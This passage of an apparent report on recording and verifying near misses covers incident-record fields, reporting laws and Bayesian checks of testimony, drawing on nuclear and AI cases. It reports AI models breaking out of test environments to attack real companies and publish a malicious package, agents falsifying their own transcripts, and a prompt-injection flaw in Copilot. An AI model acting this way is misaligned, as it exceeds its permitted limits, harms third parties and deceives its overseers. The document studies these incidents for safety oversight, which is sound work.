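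OpenAI also had less choice about disclosure than Anthropic did. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew of its own involvement, and Hugging Face's evidence included the address of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI even if OpenAI had kept quiet. The Philadelphia police had no such lead. If Anthropic had not searched its logs, or had found the tip and stayed silent, the tip would probably have stayed in the spam records indefinitely.

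Public collections of AI incidents are therefore likely to miss more events like the Philadelphia tip than events like the Hugging Face intrusion. Security teams look for intruders, but few organizations check whether an ordinary form came from an AI model. Developers could make such events easier to find by having their test systems identify themselves to every website they contact, so that recipients also have a record to search.

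## What to record when an AI system has a near miss

Most of the disputes in the earlier cases arose because a record was never made, kept or released. Historians still lack the firing instructions for B-59's nuclear torpedo, and before June 1980 NORAD kept no count of false signals from its own computers. AI developers are better placed because their software writes transcripts and logs as it runs, but they still have to decide, before anything goes wrong, what to keep.

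### The nine fields

A minimum record starts by naming the harm that occurred and the larger harm that did not. It then has nine fields, the first of which is the model's exact version and settings, which investigators need in order to rerun it. A product name is too vague. Anthropic, for example, trained two versions of Mythos 5, which misbehaved at slightly different rates, and released one. The settings include the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text and results between a model and its tools. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because its scaffolding doesn't show it all the error messages. An investigator who knew only the model's name would probably blame the model's reasoning rather than the scaffolding.

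The transcript and the tool logs establish what happened, and they should come from different sources. In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents had falsified some of their own transcript entries. A log kept by a website or cloud service is harder for a model to alter. Both kinds of record also have to be kept until someone looks for them. Anthropic found its January break-in in August, and the false tip in Philadelphia took about ten weeks to find. For the company's current Mythos model, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a default of 30 days' data retention for safety monitoring. If the company then deletes the data, evidence of a similar event in a customer's account could be lost before anyone finds it. An alert should therefore suspend deletion of data from the run that triggered it and from related runs.

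The record should have one field for the model's environment and permissions and another for what the model was told, because the Claude break-ins began with a mismatch between the two. Staff should test what the model can reach, since the design document may be wrong. The instructions show whether the model broke a rule or was never given one. The record should also state whether the model could complete the task within its limits and whether it had a working way to quit.

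Reports often omit these last two points. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 reports of AI agents acting outside their approved limits. Nine left it unclear whether the task was possible within those limits. Only one mentioned a way to stop, and that was because the stop command had failed. A second person read the same reports and agreed with the first reader about feasibility in only 55 percent of cases, mostly because one inferred an answer where the other wrote "unknown".

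The record should list each barrier and whether it worked, failed or was absent. A barrier that failed needs repair, while an absent one may reflect a deliberate decision that somebody should review. The record should also include attempts that a barrier blocked. Bouke expresses the reason as *e* = *a* × *b*, where *e* is the probability that an agent breaks its limits at a given step, *a* is the probability that it tries, and *b* is the probability that the environment lets the attempt take effect.

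In one study that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82 percent of runs and completed them in 41 percent. A log of completed violations would show only the 41 percent, the same figure as for a model that attempted them in 41 percent of runs and succeeded every time. The model that tried more often would do more damage if its developer moved it to an environment with weaker safeguards. Incident reports usually don't show this difference, because people write them after an attempt has succeeded and leave out earlier failed attempts.

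The next field covers who noticed the event, how and when. It needs separate dates for the event, its detection, the warning to those affected and publication. The AI Incident Database dates the Mythos 5 case to July 30, 2026, the day Anthropic published its account. Anyone who calculated the delay from that date would find none. Anthropic also wrote that it had notified all three affected organizations on July 27, but then wrote that it had been able to reach only two. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reported that Anthropic had not yet contacted one of them. A notification date for each organization would have removed the ambiguity.

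Risk estimates depend on exposure, so reporters should give the number of events and the number of runs separately. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, which Anthropic counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as an unsolved problem. With both numbers, readers can count repeated failures as one incident or count each one separately.

The record should include a field for what is unknown, so that readers don't take a missing answer as a "no". It should also include a dated log of changes that keeps each superseded explanation and gives the reason for dropping it. Anthropic promised to update its July account if details changed. Six weeks later, the company used a separate post to withdraw its claim about what the models believed, but the only update listed on the July page corrects the name of an evaluation. A reader who finds only that page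 could still take the claim as current.

### What existing schemes record

The OECD's 29 items and the ISO/IEC draft that builds on them are most detailed about harm and the people it affects. According to Garris, the draft now has 36 data elements in five groups, the largest of which covers the incident and its harm. The draft deliberately leaves open who must report, to whom, and what should trigger a report. Ezell and colleagues concentrate on causes, which they sort into faults in the system (such as in its training), conditions in its surroundings (such as a malicious web page), and errors in the agent's own observation or reasoning. Bouke proposes one row of data for every attempt an agent makes, with a code for how the attempt ended.

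| Scheme | Near misses | Blocked attempts |
|---|---|---|
| OECD framework, 2025 | Yes, as "hazards" | No separate item |
| ISO/IEC working draft | Yes, as incidents | No separate item announced |
| Ezell and colleagues, 2025 | The method can also be applied to hazards | Visible in the activity logs, but not counted |
| Bouke, 2026 | Only if the agent tried to exceed its limits | Yes, with a separate code |

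Bouke's record is the only one of the four that makes *a* and *b* measurable, and it also shows when an agent tried to stop and the software ignored it. But it has no field for the severity of the harm, so a model that reads a forbidden file and one that nearly shuts down a power station could produce identical rows. The OECD and ISO/IEC schemes cover severity but don't make *a* and *b* measurable, so a near-miss record has to combine the two approaches.

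The step-by-step data would also be new to most researchers. Bouke audited 102 evaluations of agent safety and found that 11 fully distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones and another 12 did so in part. The evaluations counted attempts in 17 different units, from a single tool call to a minute of running time, so a record has to state its unit. Bouke concedes that the audit's criteria reflect what Bouke's own model needs. That weakens the audit as a general judgment of the field, but it doesn't change the finding that these data are missing.

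### What the law requires

AI reporting rules in the European Union, California and New York mostly apply only after serious harm. The EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents", such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. California's SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident" at developers of the most capable models. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues explain. The European and Californian deadlines in the table also come from Sidhu and colleagues, and the New York deadline and starting date come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

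| Rule | Deadline | Must a developer report an event without harm? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | Generally no, with a partial exception for fundamental rights |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only for certain kinds of deception by a model |
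| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours, from January 1, 2027 | As in California |

The Californian exception applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It doesn't cover deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Gomez and colleagues identify this as the only trigger in SB 53 that doesn't require confirmed harm.

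The Mythos 5 run would probably not have met California's definition. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below the law's billion-dollar threshold, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. Under European law, the answer depends on whether entering a company's database counts as serious harm to property. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, might still have required Anthropic to tell the victims.

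Gomez and colleagues propose that some events should always be reportable, as a single case of smallpox is under the World Health Organization's rules. Their list includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a developer's loss of control over a model. A short list would be easier to apply and harder to evade than a general duty to report near misses. Companies do exploit exemptions. Some US states once excused them from reporting thefts of encrypted data, and companies stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the key. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites research that found consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this gap.

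### Confidential reporting in aviation

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports of the kind of event that these laws leave out. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation report voluntarily to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the aviation regulator cannot use them for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim credit it with revealing safety information that no other source had. They attribute its success to these protections and to the regulator's decision to involve the industry early.

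The protections did not work as well elsewhere. The US railroad regulator copied the system and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality can reassure employees who want to report, but companies also have to believe that taking part is worth the effort.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be easier to recruit than railroads. The companies compete intensely, share little about their models and have almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programs. AI also causes harm in many industries, so no single group of professionals sees most near misses. Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed accounts in 2026, but such accounts are a poor substitute for reports that staff can make without company approval, because the company chooses what to publish.

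If AI developers or governments try such a system, it should be confidential rather than anonymous. Because Kyodo's veteran of Okinawa was anonymous, nobody outside the news agency could find out how he knew about the launch order. In a confidential system, trained staff know who made each report and can ask how that person knows what happened before they remove the name.

### Cost, secrecy and privacy

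Near misses are too common to record all of them in full. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. Developers can have software count the routine events and have people write full records for only a few. NORAD's figures for 1979 and 1980 were similarly useful because they included both four serious alarms and thousands of routine calls. Gomez and colleagues offer a good test for choosing which near misses to record in full, which is whether they revealed a way of failing that could affect other systems.

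Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A candid list of failed barriers could help someone sue the company, so its lawyers will want the list to be vague. Lawmakers could protect near-miss reports, as they do in aviation, but victims would object if this also covered events that hurt them. The protection should therefore apply to the report but not to the underlying logs, which a court could still demand.

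Companies could also report the basic facts first and the causes later, as Wei and Heim suggest for severe incidents. This would reduce the risk of committing to an early explanation that turns out to be wrong. Anthropic could have reported this way in July.

Transcripts can contain users' private information, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company has removed their names. As a partial solution, Ezell and colleagues separate what a report should include from what a developer should keep for investigators who ask. Trade secrets can also go in the second group. But the public then has to trust the investigators, so investigators need the right to disclose that a company has withheld something.

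A published transcript can also show readers how to carry out an attack. This risk was fairly small in the Claude cases because the models used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript with light redactions. A transcript that contains an unknown software flaw or instructions for a biological weapon should stay with vetted investigators. The public version can still include the times, the barriers and a note of what is missing.

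### A sample record for the Mythos 5 run

Anthropic's accounts and the public logs of PyPI, the Python software registry, are enough to fill in most of a record for this incident. In the table, "blank" means Anthropic's accounts do not contain the answer, though the published transcript may supply some of the details. The log of changes includes Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which came between the two main accounts.

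| Field | Entry | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that occurred | Malicious code ran on 15 computers; the model entered a security company's database | The company's name and losses |
| Harm that did not | Theft of login details from many ordinary PyPI users | |
| Model and settings | Claude Mythos 5, one copy working alone | Exact version; reasoning settings |
| Transcript and logs | 1,881 actions; transcript published; PyPI's logs public | The test environment's network logs |
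| Environment | Fictional company network built by Irregular; the model reached the real internet at about action 30 | Who made the configuration error, and how |
| What the model was told | Find the hidden information; everything is simulated; there is no internet access | Whether it could quit |
| Who noticed, how and when | Anthropic's staff, on July 24, 2026, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure; published July 30 | Date of the run; when the security company learned of it |
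| Exposure | One harmful run among 141,006 that Anthropic searched in July | Runs of this exercise; runs with a live connection |
| Unknown | Whether the model sincerely believed in the simulation; whether the task had a permitted solution | |
| Changes to the account | July 30: sincere belief, package online for about an hour. August 31: deeper analysis under way. September 9: biased belief, about 90 minutes. September 10: less than an hour | |

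The barriers need a list of their own.

| Barrier | State | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Failed | The connection was open |
| Limits on permitted targets | Absent | The instructions set none |
| Safeguards on released models | Absent by choice | In a later test, one of them would have denied 66% of the model's actions |
| Live monitoring | Apparently absent | Anthropic listed it among the measures that could have helped |
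| The model's restraint | Failed | It wrote that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, then published it |
| Sign-up checks at PyPI and email providers | Delayed the attack, then failed | The model chose its plan by action 69 and published at about action 1,400 |
| Isolation of the security companies' scanners | Failed at one company | A scanner leaked login details |
| PyPI's quarantine | Worked | It took effect within 18 minutes, according to Hakan |
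| Time limit on the run | Ended the attack by chance | The model was preparing another package |

The sign-up checks are easy to overlook in a narrative of the attack. These ordinary defenses against spam and fake accounts delayed a capable model for roughly 1,300 actions, which would have given a live monitor plenty of time to stop it. Counting the model's failed registrations would show how much each check contributed to that delay.

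The sources conflict on whether the task had a permitted solution. Bouke classifies it as impossible within the rules. Anthropic considers it plausible that the exercise's designers meant the model to publish a package, but is unsure. Irregular built the exercise and should know. In July, Anthropic wrote that Irregular was conducting its own investigation.

The most important missing figure is exposure, the number of times the model attempted the exercise with a live connection and so could have done harm. Many of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July search may have had no live connection. One harmful event is an observed 100% rate of harm if Mythos 5 attempted this exercise with a live connection only once, but a much lower rate if it did so a thousand times. Anthropic could probably work out the number from its logs.

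## How to test whether a reported near miss happened as described

Few near misses are as well documented as the Mythos 5 run. Investigators usually start with somebody's report and have to decide which parts to believe. The table compares how eight reports changed as new sources appeared.

| Case | First claim | Later sources | What grew | What shrank | What held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | A captain came close to using a nuclear torpedo | Other officers' recollections; US logs | Arkhipov's role, up to a deciding vote | Support for a vote or an order to launch | The torpedo, the harassment, a captain under severe strain |
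| Okinawa, 1962 | Missile crews received a launch order by mistake | Bordne's fuller account; veterans' denials | A threat to shoot a lieutenant | Confidence that any launch order came | Bordne's post at a nuclear missile site |
| US warnings, 1979–80 | Someone loaded an exercise tape into the wrong computer | Declassified memos; a Senate report; a memoir | The level the alarm had reached; the 3 a.m. call | Certainty about the cause; later, support for the call | The alarms and their times |
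| Able Archer, 1983 | Soviet air units went on alert for training | A defector; a 1990 review; Perroots's memo; East European files | Evidence of nuclear preparations | The claim that Soviet leaders expected an attack | The air alert |
| Claude break-ins, 2026 | Three cases, caused by sincere belief in a simulation | Anthropic's September report; PyPI's logs | The number of cases; the damage | The sincere belief; the reassuring decision to stop | The open connection and the break-ins |
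| Drone story, 2023 | A drone attacked its operator in a simulated test | An Air Force denial; the speaker's correction | Headlines about a "killed" operator | The whole event | An argument about a hazard |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | An unknown AI system broke in over a weekend | OpenAI's reports; an outside review | What the models reached; earlier warnings | OpenAI's apparent part in catching the attack | The dates and the stolen credentials |
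| Philadelphia, 2026 | An AI model sent a false murder tip | News reports | Little so far | Little so far | The tip and its date |

In most of these cases, people still accepted that the basic event had happened but revised their accounts of what caused it, what somebody had believed or who had prevented the harm. The exceptions are the launch order on Okinawa and the drone simulation, where the claim that the event happened at all depended on one named person's account.

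Whether checking made an incident look more or less serious depended largely on who first reported it. Organizations tended to understate their own failures. The alarm of November 1979 had gone higher than officials told reporters, and Claude had done more damage than Anthropic first described. Stories that began with one person's recollection tended to look weaker once others checked them. B-59 fits this pattern only partly, because two of Orlov's shipmates backed his account of the order and described another order. Eight cases that are not a random sample can't establish a rule, but they are evidence against simply discounting the most dramatic claims.

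The people credited with preventing a disaster also became more important in the retelling. Krepon (2010), an arms control analyst, wrote that two officers on B-59 voted to fire and that Arkhipov "voted nay". He added that oral histories are only as reliable as the storytellers' memories, and he invited corrections. Readers are more likely to remember the vote than that warning.

Superseded accounts of an incident stay in circulation. Long after NORAD had conceded that nobody could reproduce the 1979 failure, the Union of Concerned Scientists still said a technician had caused it by mistakenly loading a training tape into a computer. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated database entry dated September 1, lists three victims and gives misconfigured tests as the cause. Anthropic revised both points eight days later. Corrections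 can also keep part of the old account. When Peace News revised its account of B-59 after nine years, it still wrote "we know" that Savitsky needed two other officers' consent.

An old account of one incident can become evidence for a claim about another. In a message printed with Tovish's article, Bruce Blair gave three examples of nuclear mistakes to show that the Okinawa story was plausible. One was the night in 1979 when Brzezinski supposedly received calls about a Soviet attack. That year's big false alarm did happen, but in mid-morning, so the example is weaker than Blair thought.

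### Split the report into separate claims

A near-miss report usually makes five claims: that an event occurred, what caused it, what the people or models involved believed, which barrier stopped it, and what harm could have followed. Each claim needs its own grade because good evidence for one may provide little support for the others. For the last claim, this stage tests only whether the harm was possible. How probable it was belongs to a separate judgment of how close the event came to causing harm.

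Beliefs are usually the hardest to establish, and the best evidence is a private record from the time. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser during Able Archer, recalled in 1988 that Reagan had taken reports of Soviet fear to mean the Soviets were either pretending or paranoid in ways "we could not let bother us." Miles cites this recollection in arguing that there was no real scare. The National Security Archive contrasts it with Reagan's diary entry for November 18, 1983, a week after the exercise, in which he wrote that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them it had no intention of attacking.

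Both sources mention paranoia, but Reagan wants to respond to it in the diary and ignore it in McFarlane's account. The diary is better evidence of Reagan's view, though not of what Soviet leaders felt.

### Rate each source for each claim

Investigators should ask whether a source had access to the event, how much time passed between the event and the source's account, whether the source was independent of the others, and what stake it had in the investigation's conclusion. They should rate each source separately for each claim, since the same witness can be excellent on one point and useless on another.

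| Source and claim | Access | Time elapsed | Independence | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The *Beale*'s log, on when B-59 surfaced | Direct | Minutes | Independent of the Soviet witnesses | Little |
| Arkhipov, on events on the tower | Direct | 35 years | Answering a published story | Strong: protecting the navy |
| Ketov, on events on the tower | None; he was on another submarine | 50 years | Unknown source | Some: protecting the brigade |
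| Bordne, on the coded message | Direct | At least 44 years | His own memory | Some: he had written a memoir |
| Bordne, on the lieutenant's launch order | One side of a phone call | About 50 years | Depends on Bassett | As above |
| Anthropic, on what its models did | Complete transcripts | Days to months | Partly checkable against outside logs | Strong |

Adding these ratings into a single score would be a mistake, because a witness who was on another submarine didn't see what happened, however sincere and disinterested they are. A source's interests can also make a claim more or less credible, so an admission that damages the source deserves more trust than a reassurance from the same source.

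### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to work out what happened in a single case. *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney, 2012) describes its two main tests. A hoop test looks for something that must be present if the claim is true. Failing it eliminates the claim, while passing it means only that the claim could still be true. A smoking-gun test looks for something that would almost never be present if the claim were false. Passing it confirms the claim, but failing it doesn't refute the claim.

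A file from the court-martial Bordne describes would be strong evidence for his account if it mentioned the launch order, because it is hard to see how else the file could exist. The National Security Archive requested such records, and according to The Intercept its request also covered the official history of Bordne's missile group, but there has been no public result. Until the Air Force reports on its search, the lack of a file is only weak evidence against his account.

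One hoop test for Bordne's account is whether crews in 1962 received codes in the middle of a shift. Mindling also suggests checking whether the missiles on Okinawa had permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without a code from arming a warhead. He writes that American weapons in Europe had them more than a month before the crisis. If those on Okinawa did too, the crews would presumably have needed an unlocking code, which Bordne doesn't mention.

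Mahoney adds that some hoop tests are harder to pass than others. Bordne passed an easy one by correctly describing the routine at Bolo Point, which any veteran of the site could have done. The stolen credentials that Hugging Face and OpenAI each found matched, which was a much harder test to pass. Failing a smoking-gun test can also weaken a claim. If court-martial files from 1962 nearly always survive and a thorough search finds none, the claim loses a good deal of support.

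Both tests depend on generalizations that may be wrong, such as the assumption that a real drone simulation would have left traces outsiders could find. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, would drop the two categories, because the strength of evidence for a claim is always a matter of degree rather than pass or fail.

### How much testimony and silence should count

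Bayes' rule gives a way to combine such degrees of support. In its odds form, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence makes no difference.

For a claim like the one about Okinawa, an investigator might start, before hearing any witness, with odds of 1 to 20 that a missile crew received an apparently valid launch order by mistake. The numbers here are only illustrative. A crew member then testifies that this happened, and the investigator judges the testimony ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 1/20 × 10 = 1/2, or 1 to 2, a probability of about 33%.

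Nobody else from the crews supports the story. If the story is false, the probability of that silence is close to 1. If a true event would have produced corroboration with a probability of 0.8, the probability of silence is only 0.2, so the silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.2. The odds that the story is true then fall from 1 to 2 to 1 to 10, or about 9%. If the chance of corroboration was only 0.3, the ratio is 0.7 and the result is about 26%. Both calculations use the same prior odds and the same witness, so the results differ only because of the assumed chance of corroboration.

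Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, hold that arguments from missing evidence are legitimate but vary in strength, although people often treat them all as fallacies. The strength depends on whether the event would have left witnesses or records, whether those would have survived, whether the witnesses or record holders would have come forward, and whether somebody looked in the right place.

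The reported Okinawa incident had dozens of potential witnesses, which suggests a high chance of corroboration, though secrecy and fifty years of deaths lower it. The searches for witnesses were also limited. Mindling posted questions on his website and got no comments, and TAC Missileers' *Fact or Fiction* passed on a reporter's open request for information to visitors to a veterans' site. Men who avoid such sites and reunions may never have heard about these requests.

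Bordne told The Intercept in 2015 that he had recently spoken to two other members of his crew, and that all three perfectly remembered walking outside after the shift. The details he gave were the breeze and the blue sky, so it is unclear what the other two remembered about the order. Nobody seems to have followed up with them, though interviewing them separately would have done more to settle the claim than any argument about launch doors.

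Investigators also have to check whether a witness who supposedly stayed silent about a story really did. Peace News treats the fact that Arkhipov "did not deny" Orlov's story as evidence for it. But Arkhipov publicly replied to the story in a 1997 talk, and his account did not include the order Orlov described.

### Compare the claim with specific alternatives

A report can be false in many ways, and the weight of a piece of evidence depends on which one an investigator has in mind. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other candidate is a stranger, but much weaker if the other candidate is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it.

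The Okinawa report has at least two possible explanations other than a launch order. The crew may have mistaken a practice message for an order, or nothing unusual may have happened that night and the memory may have formed later. The next table divides the 20 parts against the claim between these alternatives. The practice message gets a much higher figure than the ordinary night because a frightening practice message could easily produce testimony like Bordne's.

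| Explanation | Starting weight | Relative probability of the testimony | Weight after the testimony | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An apparently valid launch order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| A practice message mistaken for an order | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 73% |
| Nothing unusual | 16 | 0.025 | 0.4 | 18% |

The last column multiplies the first explanation's weight by 0.2, as before, and leaves the other two unchanged, because neither would have led to an inquest or a court-martial. The launch order still has a probability of 9%, but most of the remaining probability goes to a real scare with a less serious cause. A reader can therefore doubt the order without believing that the witness invented everything. Different weights could change the ranking.

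The weight of each new piece of evidence also depends on the evidence already counted. If a writer only repeats Bordne's story, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds don't change. A man who denies the story should be counted as denying it, and not also as one of the people who stayed silent.

Fairfield and Charman concede that such numbers are partly arbitrary. They suggest trying several starting odds, or publishing only the likelihood ratios so that readers can supply their own. The calculation is most useful for finding exactly where two people disagree. For example, two historians who both think Bordne is sincere may disagree only about how long fifty airmen can keep a secret, and they can look for evidence on that.

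### Applying the procedure to AI

Logs are usually the best evidence of what an AI system did, especially if the system could not edit them. They are much less useful for establishing why it did it. For example, Mythos 5's claims that its surroundings were simulated are about as likely under biased reasoning as under an honest mistake, so they do little to show which occurred.

Anthropic's test with fresh copies of the model was more informative because the two explanations predicted different results. Ezell and colleagues also caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produces its actions.

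A developer has excellent access to the evidence but also a strong interest in how the incident is described, so readers should not accept the explanations in its summary until someone has tested them. The affected party's records can confirm times and effects, as PyPI's logs did for the malicious package, but they seldom contain anything about a model's reasons.

Outsiders need access to transcripts to test whether a reported near miss happened as described. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories establish that the flaw existed, but not whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Activity logs and reasoning traces could help distinguish these two explanations if the investigators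 choose which transcripts to read.

A developer that searches its logs and reports no further incidents is also relying on an absence of evidence, but it can measure how often its search misses incidents. Staff could hide staged incidents among the transcripts without telling the people who design the search. If the search finds 80 percent of them, finding no real incidents multiplies the odds that the logs contain one similar incident by about 0.2, as in the Okinawa example. The measurement would apply only to incidents that resemble the staged ones.

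### Status labels

A short label can tell readers how well supported a claim is. It should apply to one claim, never to a whole story.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Records from the time or independent witnesses with good access support it, and no serious alternative remains | False warnings appeared on US displays in 1979 and 1980 |
| Probable | The evidence favors it, but a credible alternative remains | Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared under water |
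| Disputed | Good sources conflict and neither side is clearly ahead | Soviet leaders feared that Able Archer hid an attack |
| Untested | It depends on one source or a common origin, and nobody else has checked it | OpenAI raised its own alert on July 19 |
| Doubtful | The evidence is mostly against it, but nobody has disproved it | Crews on Okinawa received an apparently valid launch order |
| Rejected | Its only source has withdrawn it, or reliable records contradict it | The US Air Force ran a simulation in which a drone attacked its operator |

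Each label needs a date, a reason and a note of what evidence would change it. A label should never be raised just because more outlets repeat the claim. A source with new access can raise or lower it, and so can the discovery that two supposedly independent sources had a common origin. If someone proposes a new explanation, Fairfield and Charman advise restarting the comparison with it included.

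If only the responsible organization has investigated a cause, the report should label it "probable" at most, even if the investigation was thorough. That would apply to Anthropic's September finding of biased reasoning. When a label changes, editors should recheck every claim that relied on it, as with Blair's use of the Brzezinski story. A fixed review date would help, because otherwise a correction depends on someone happening to revisit the subject.

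### Acting before the proof is complete

Strict standards can delay a warning until it is no longer useful. Daniel Ellsberg, a Defense Department consultant during the missile crisis, argued for publishing Bordne's account before anyone had confirmed it. In a message printed with Tovish's article, Ellsberg wrote that its implications for "present dangers" were too urgent to leave to a routine records request, and that Congress would investigate only if the article appeared. Publication brought out new evidence, but most of it counted against Bordne's account.

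People can act on a report before deciding whether to believe it. In *On the Absence of Evidence*, Tuzet (2015) draws a related distinction in law between what is plausibly true and what a court should take as true. A court can acquit someone who may well be guilty, because it has a rule for what to do when proof is missing.

If a precaution has a downside of *C* and would avert harm of *B* if the claim is true, it is worth taking when the probability of the claim exceeds *C*/*B*. A precaution with a downside of 1 that would avert harm of 50 is worth taking above 2%. In the Okinawa example, an investigator who arrives at 9% and one who arrives at 26% should both take it, even though they disagree about the silence. If it would avert harm of only 5, the threshold is 20%, and only the investigator at 26% should take it.

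An AI developer can disconnect its tests from the internet at the first credible report, because that takes little effort. Retraining a model takes far more effort and may be the wrong remedy, so the developer usually needs better evidence about the cause before doing it.

Low thresholds can also do harm, since frequent false warnings teach people to ignore later ones. Publishers can reduce this harm by displaying the status of a claim prominently. The Intercept's article on Okinawa included the caveat that there was "no way to know for certain" whether the story was true, but it appeared near the end, and the headline stated the story as fact. Adding "airman says" to the headline would have shown that the story was one person's account without delaying the warning.

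## How to judge how close an event came to disaster

How close an event came to disaster is the probability, from a given moment, that it would lead to a specific harm. People who agree on every detail of a near miss can still disagree about how close it was, often because they have different harms in mind or are judging from different moments.

The probability of harm changes as an event unfolds, so the estimate depends on the starting point. Once the event is over, the probability is zero because the analyst knows the harm did not occur. The analyst therefore has to choose an earlier moment and ask what could still have happened from there.

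### Multiplying the chances of failure

Engineers work this out with an event tree, a diagram that starts at the chosen point and splits at each remaining barrier into one branch where the barrier holds and one where it fails. For three barriers, the path to harm has this probability:

closeness = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed) × P(third fails, given that both failed)

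If several paths lead to the same harm, the analyst adds their probabilities.

In the earlier hospital example, an AI system recommended a tenfold overdose of a painkiller. The harm is the patient's death, and the starting point is just after the first dose. Suppose the probability is 0.2 that the nurse misses the error, 0.1 that a pharmacist who reviews the order misses it, and 0.1 that emergency treatment fails. If these failures are unrelated, the closeness is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

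But the nurse and the pharmacist may both be checking the dose against a chart that contains the AI system's error. The pharmacist would then usually miss whatever the nurse had missed, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If the pharmacist's probability of failure rises to 0.9, the closeness is 0.018, or about 1 in 55. The hospital has the same three barriers as before, but the patient is nine times as likely to die.

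A count of barriers also includes those that could not have worked in the circumstances. If the pharmacist reviews orders only on weekdays, the probability that this barrier fails on a Saturday is 1.

According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1958 called the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation a "negligible factor", partly because a detonation required "four separate control mechanisms". In 1961, a single accident operated most of the mechanisms in a hydrogen bomb.

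### The Goldsboro bombs

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber with a fuel leak broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew members. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell from it. Each had a yield of about 3.8 megatons, some 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

To use a Mark 39, the crew first had to pull out its safety pins with a cord and send a 28-volt signal that turned a switch inside the bomb from "safe" to "arm". After they dropped it, the rest was automatic. Rods slid out of the falling bomb and triggered a generator, which started a battery and a 42-second timer. A pressure switch detected that the bomb had fallen far enough, the timer started a high-voltage battery, and a switch in the nose sent the firing signal when the bomb hit the ground.

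At Goldsboro, the plane twisted as it broke apart and pulled the pins from both bombs. One bomb's parachute opened, its timer ran down, and its nose switch closed on impact. The arm/safe switch was still on "safe", so the firing circuit had no charge and the bomb did not explode.

Writers have disagreed ever since about how many safeguards failed. The physicist Ralph Lapp wrote in his book *Kill and Overkill* that the fall had set off five of six interlocking safety mechanisms. *Brush with Catastrophe?*, an online history, quotes Lapp along with two later counts. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense at the time of the accident, said in the early 1980s that the bomb had gone through all but one of "six or seven steps". Chuck Hansen, a historian of nuclear weapons, wrote in 2000 that official reports put the number of failed safeguards at three of four.

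Parker Jones reviewed Lapp's account in 1969 as a safety supervisor at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bomb's safety devices. Ladkin (2013) explains in *USAF Nuclear Accidents prior to 1967* that Parker Jones found several errors, including the stated yield of 24 megatons, but agreed that only one switch had prevented a detonation. Parker Jones counted four safeguards. Later summaries agree that the aircraft's break-up disabled two of them and that the switch held, but describe the remaining one differently. A passage quoted in *Atom bomb nearly exploded over North Carolina in 1961* says it was not effective in the air, while *Document reveals 1961 nuclear close call over North Carolina* says the fall set it off. Both descriptions would fit a device that protects a bomb only until it drops.

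In *Goldsboro 19 steps away from detonation*, Maggelet (2013) rejects the claim that the bomb was one step from exploding. He points out that two crew members had to apply a specific voltage and current for a specific time before the switch could turn.

| Account | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Lapp, 1962 | Five of six set off | Interlocking safety mechanisms |
| Parker Jones, 1969 | One of four held | Safety mechanisms |
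| McNamara, early 1980s | All but one of six or seven completed | Steps in the arming mechanism |
| Hansen, 2000 | Three of four completed | Arming steps |
| Maggelet, 2013 | 19 remaining | Steps to a detonation |

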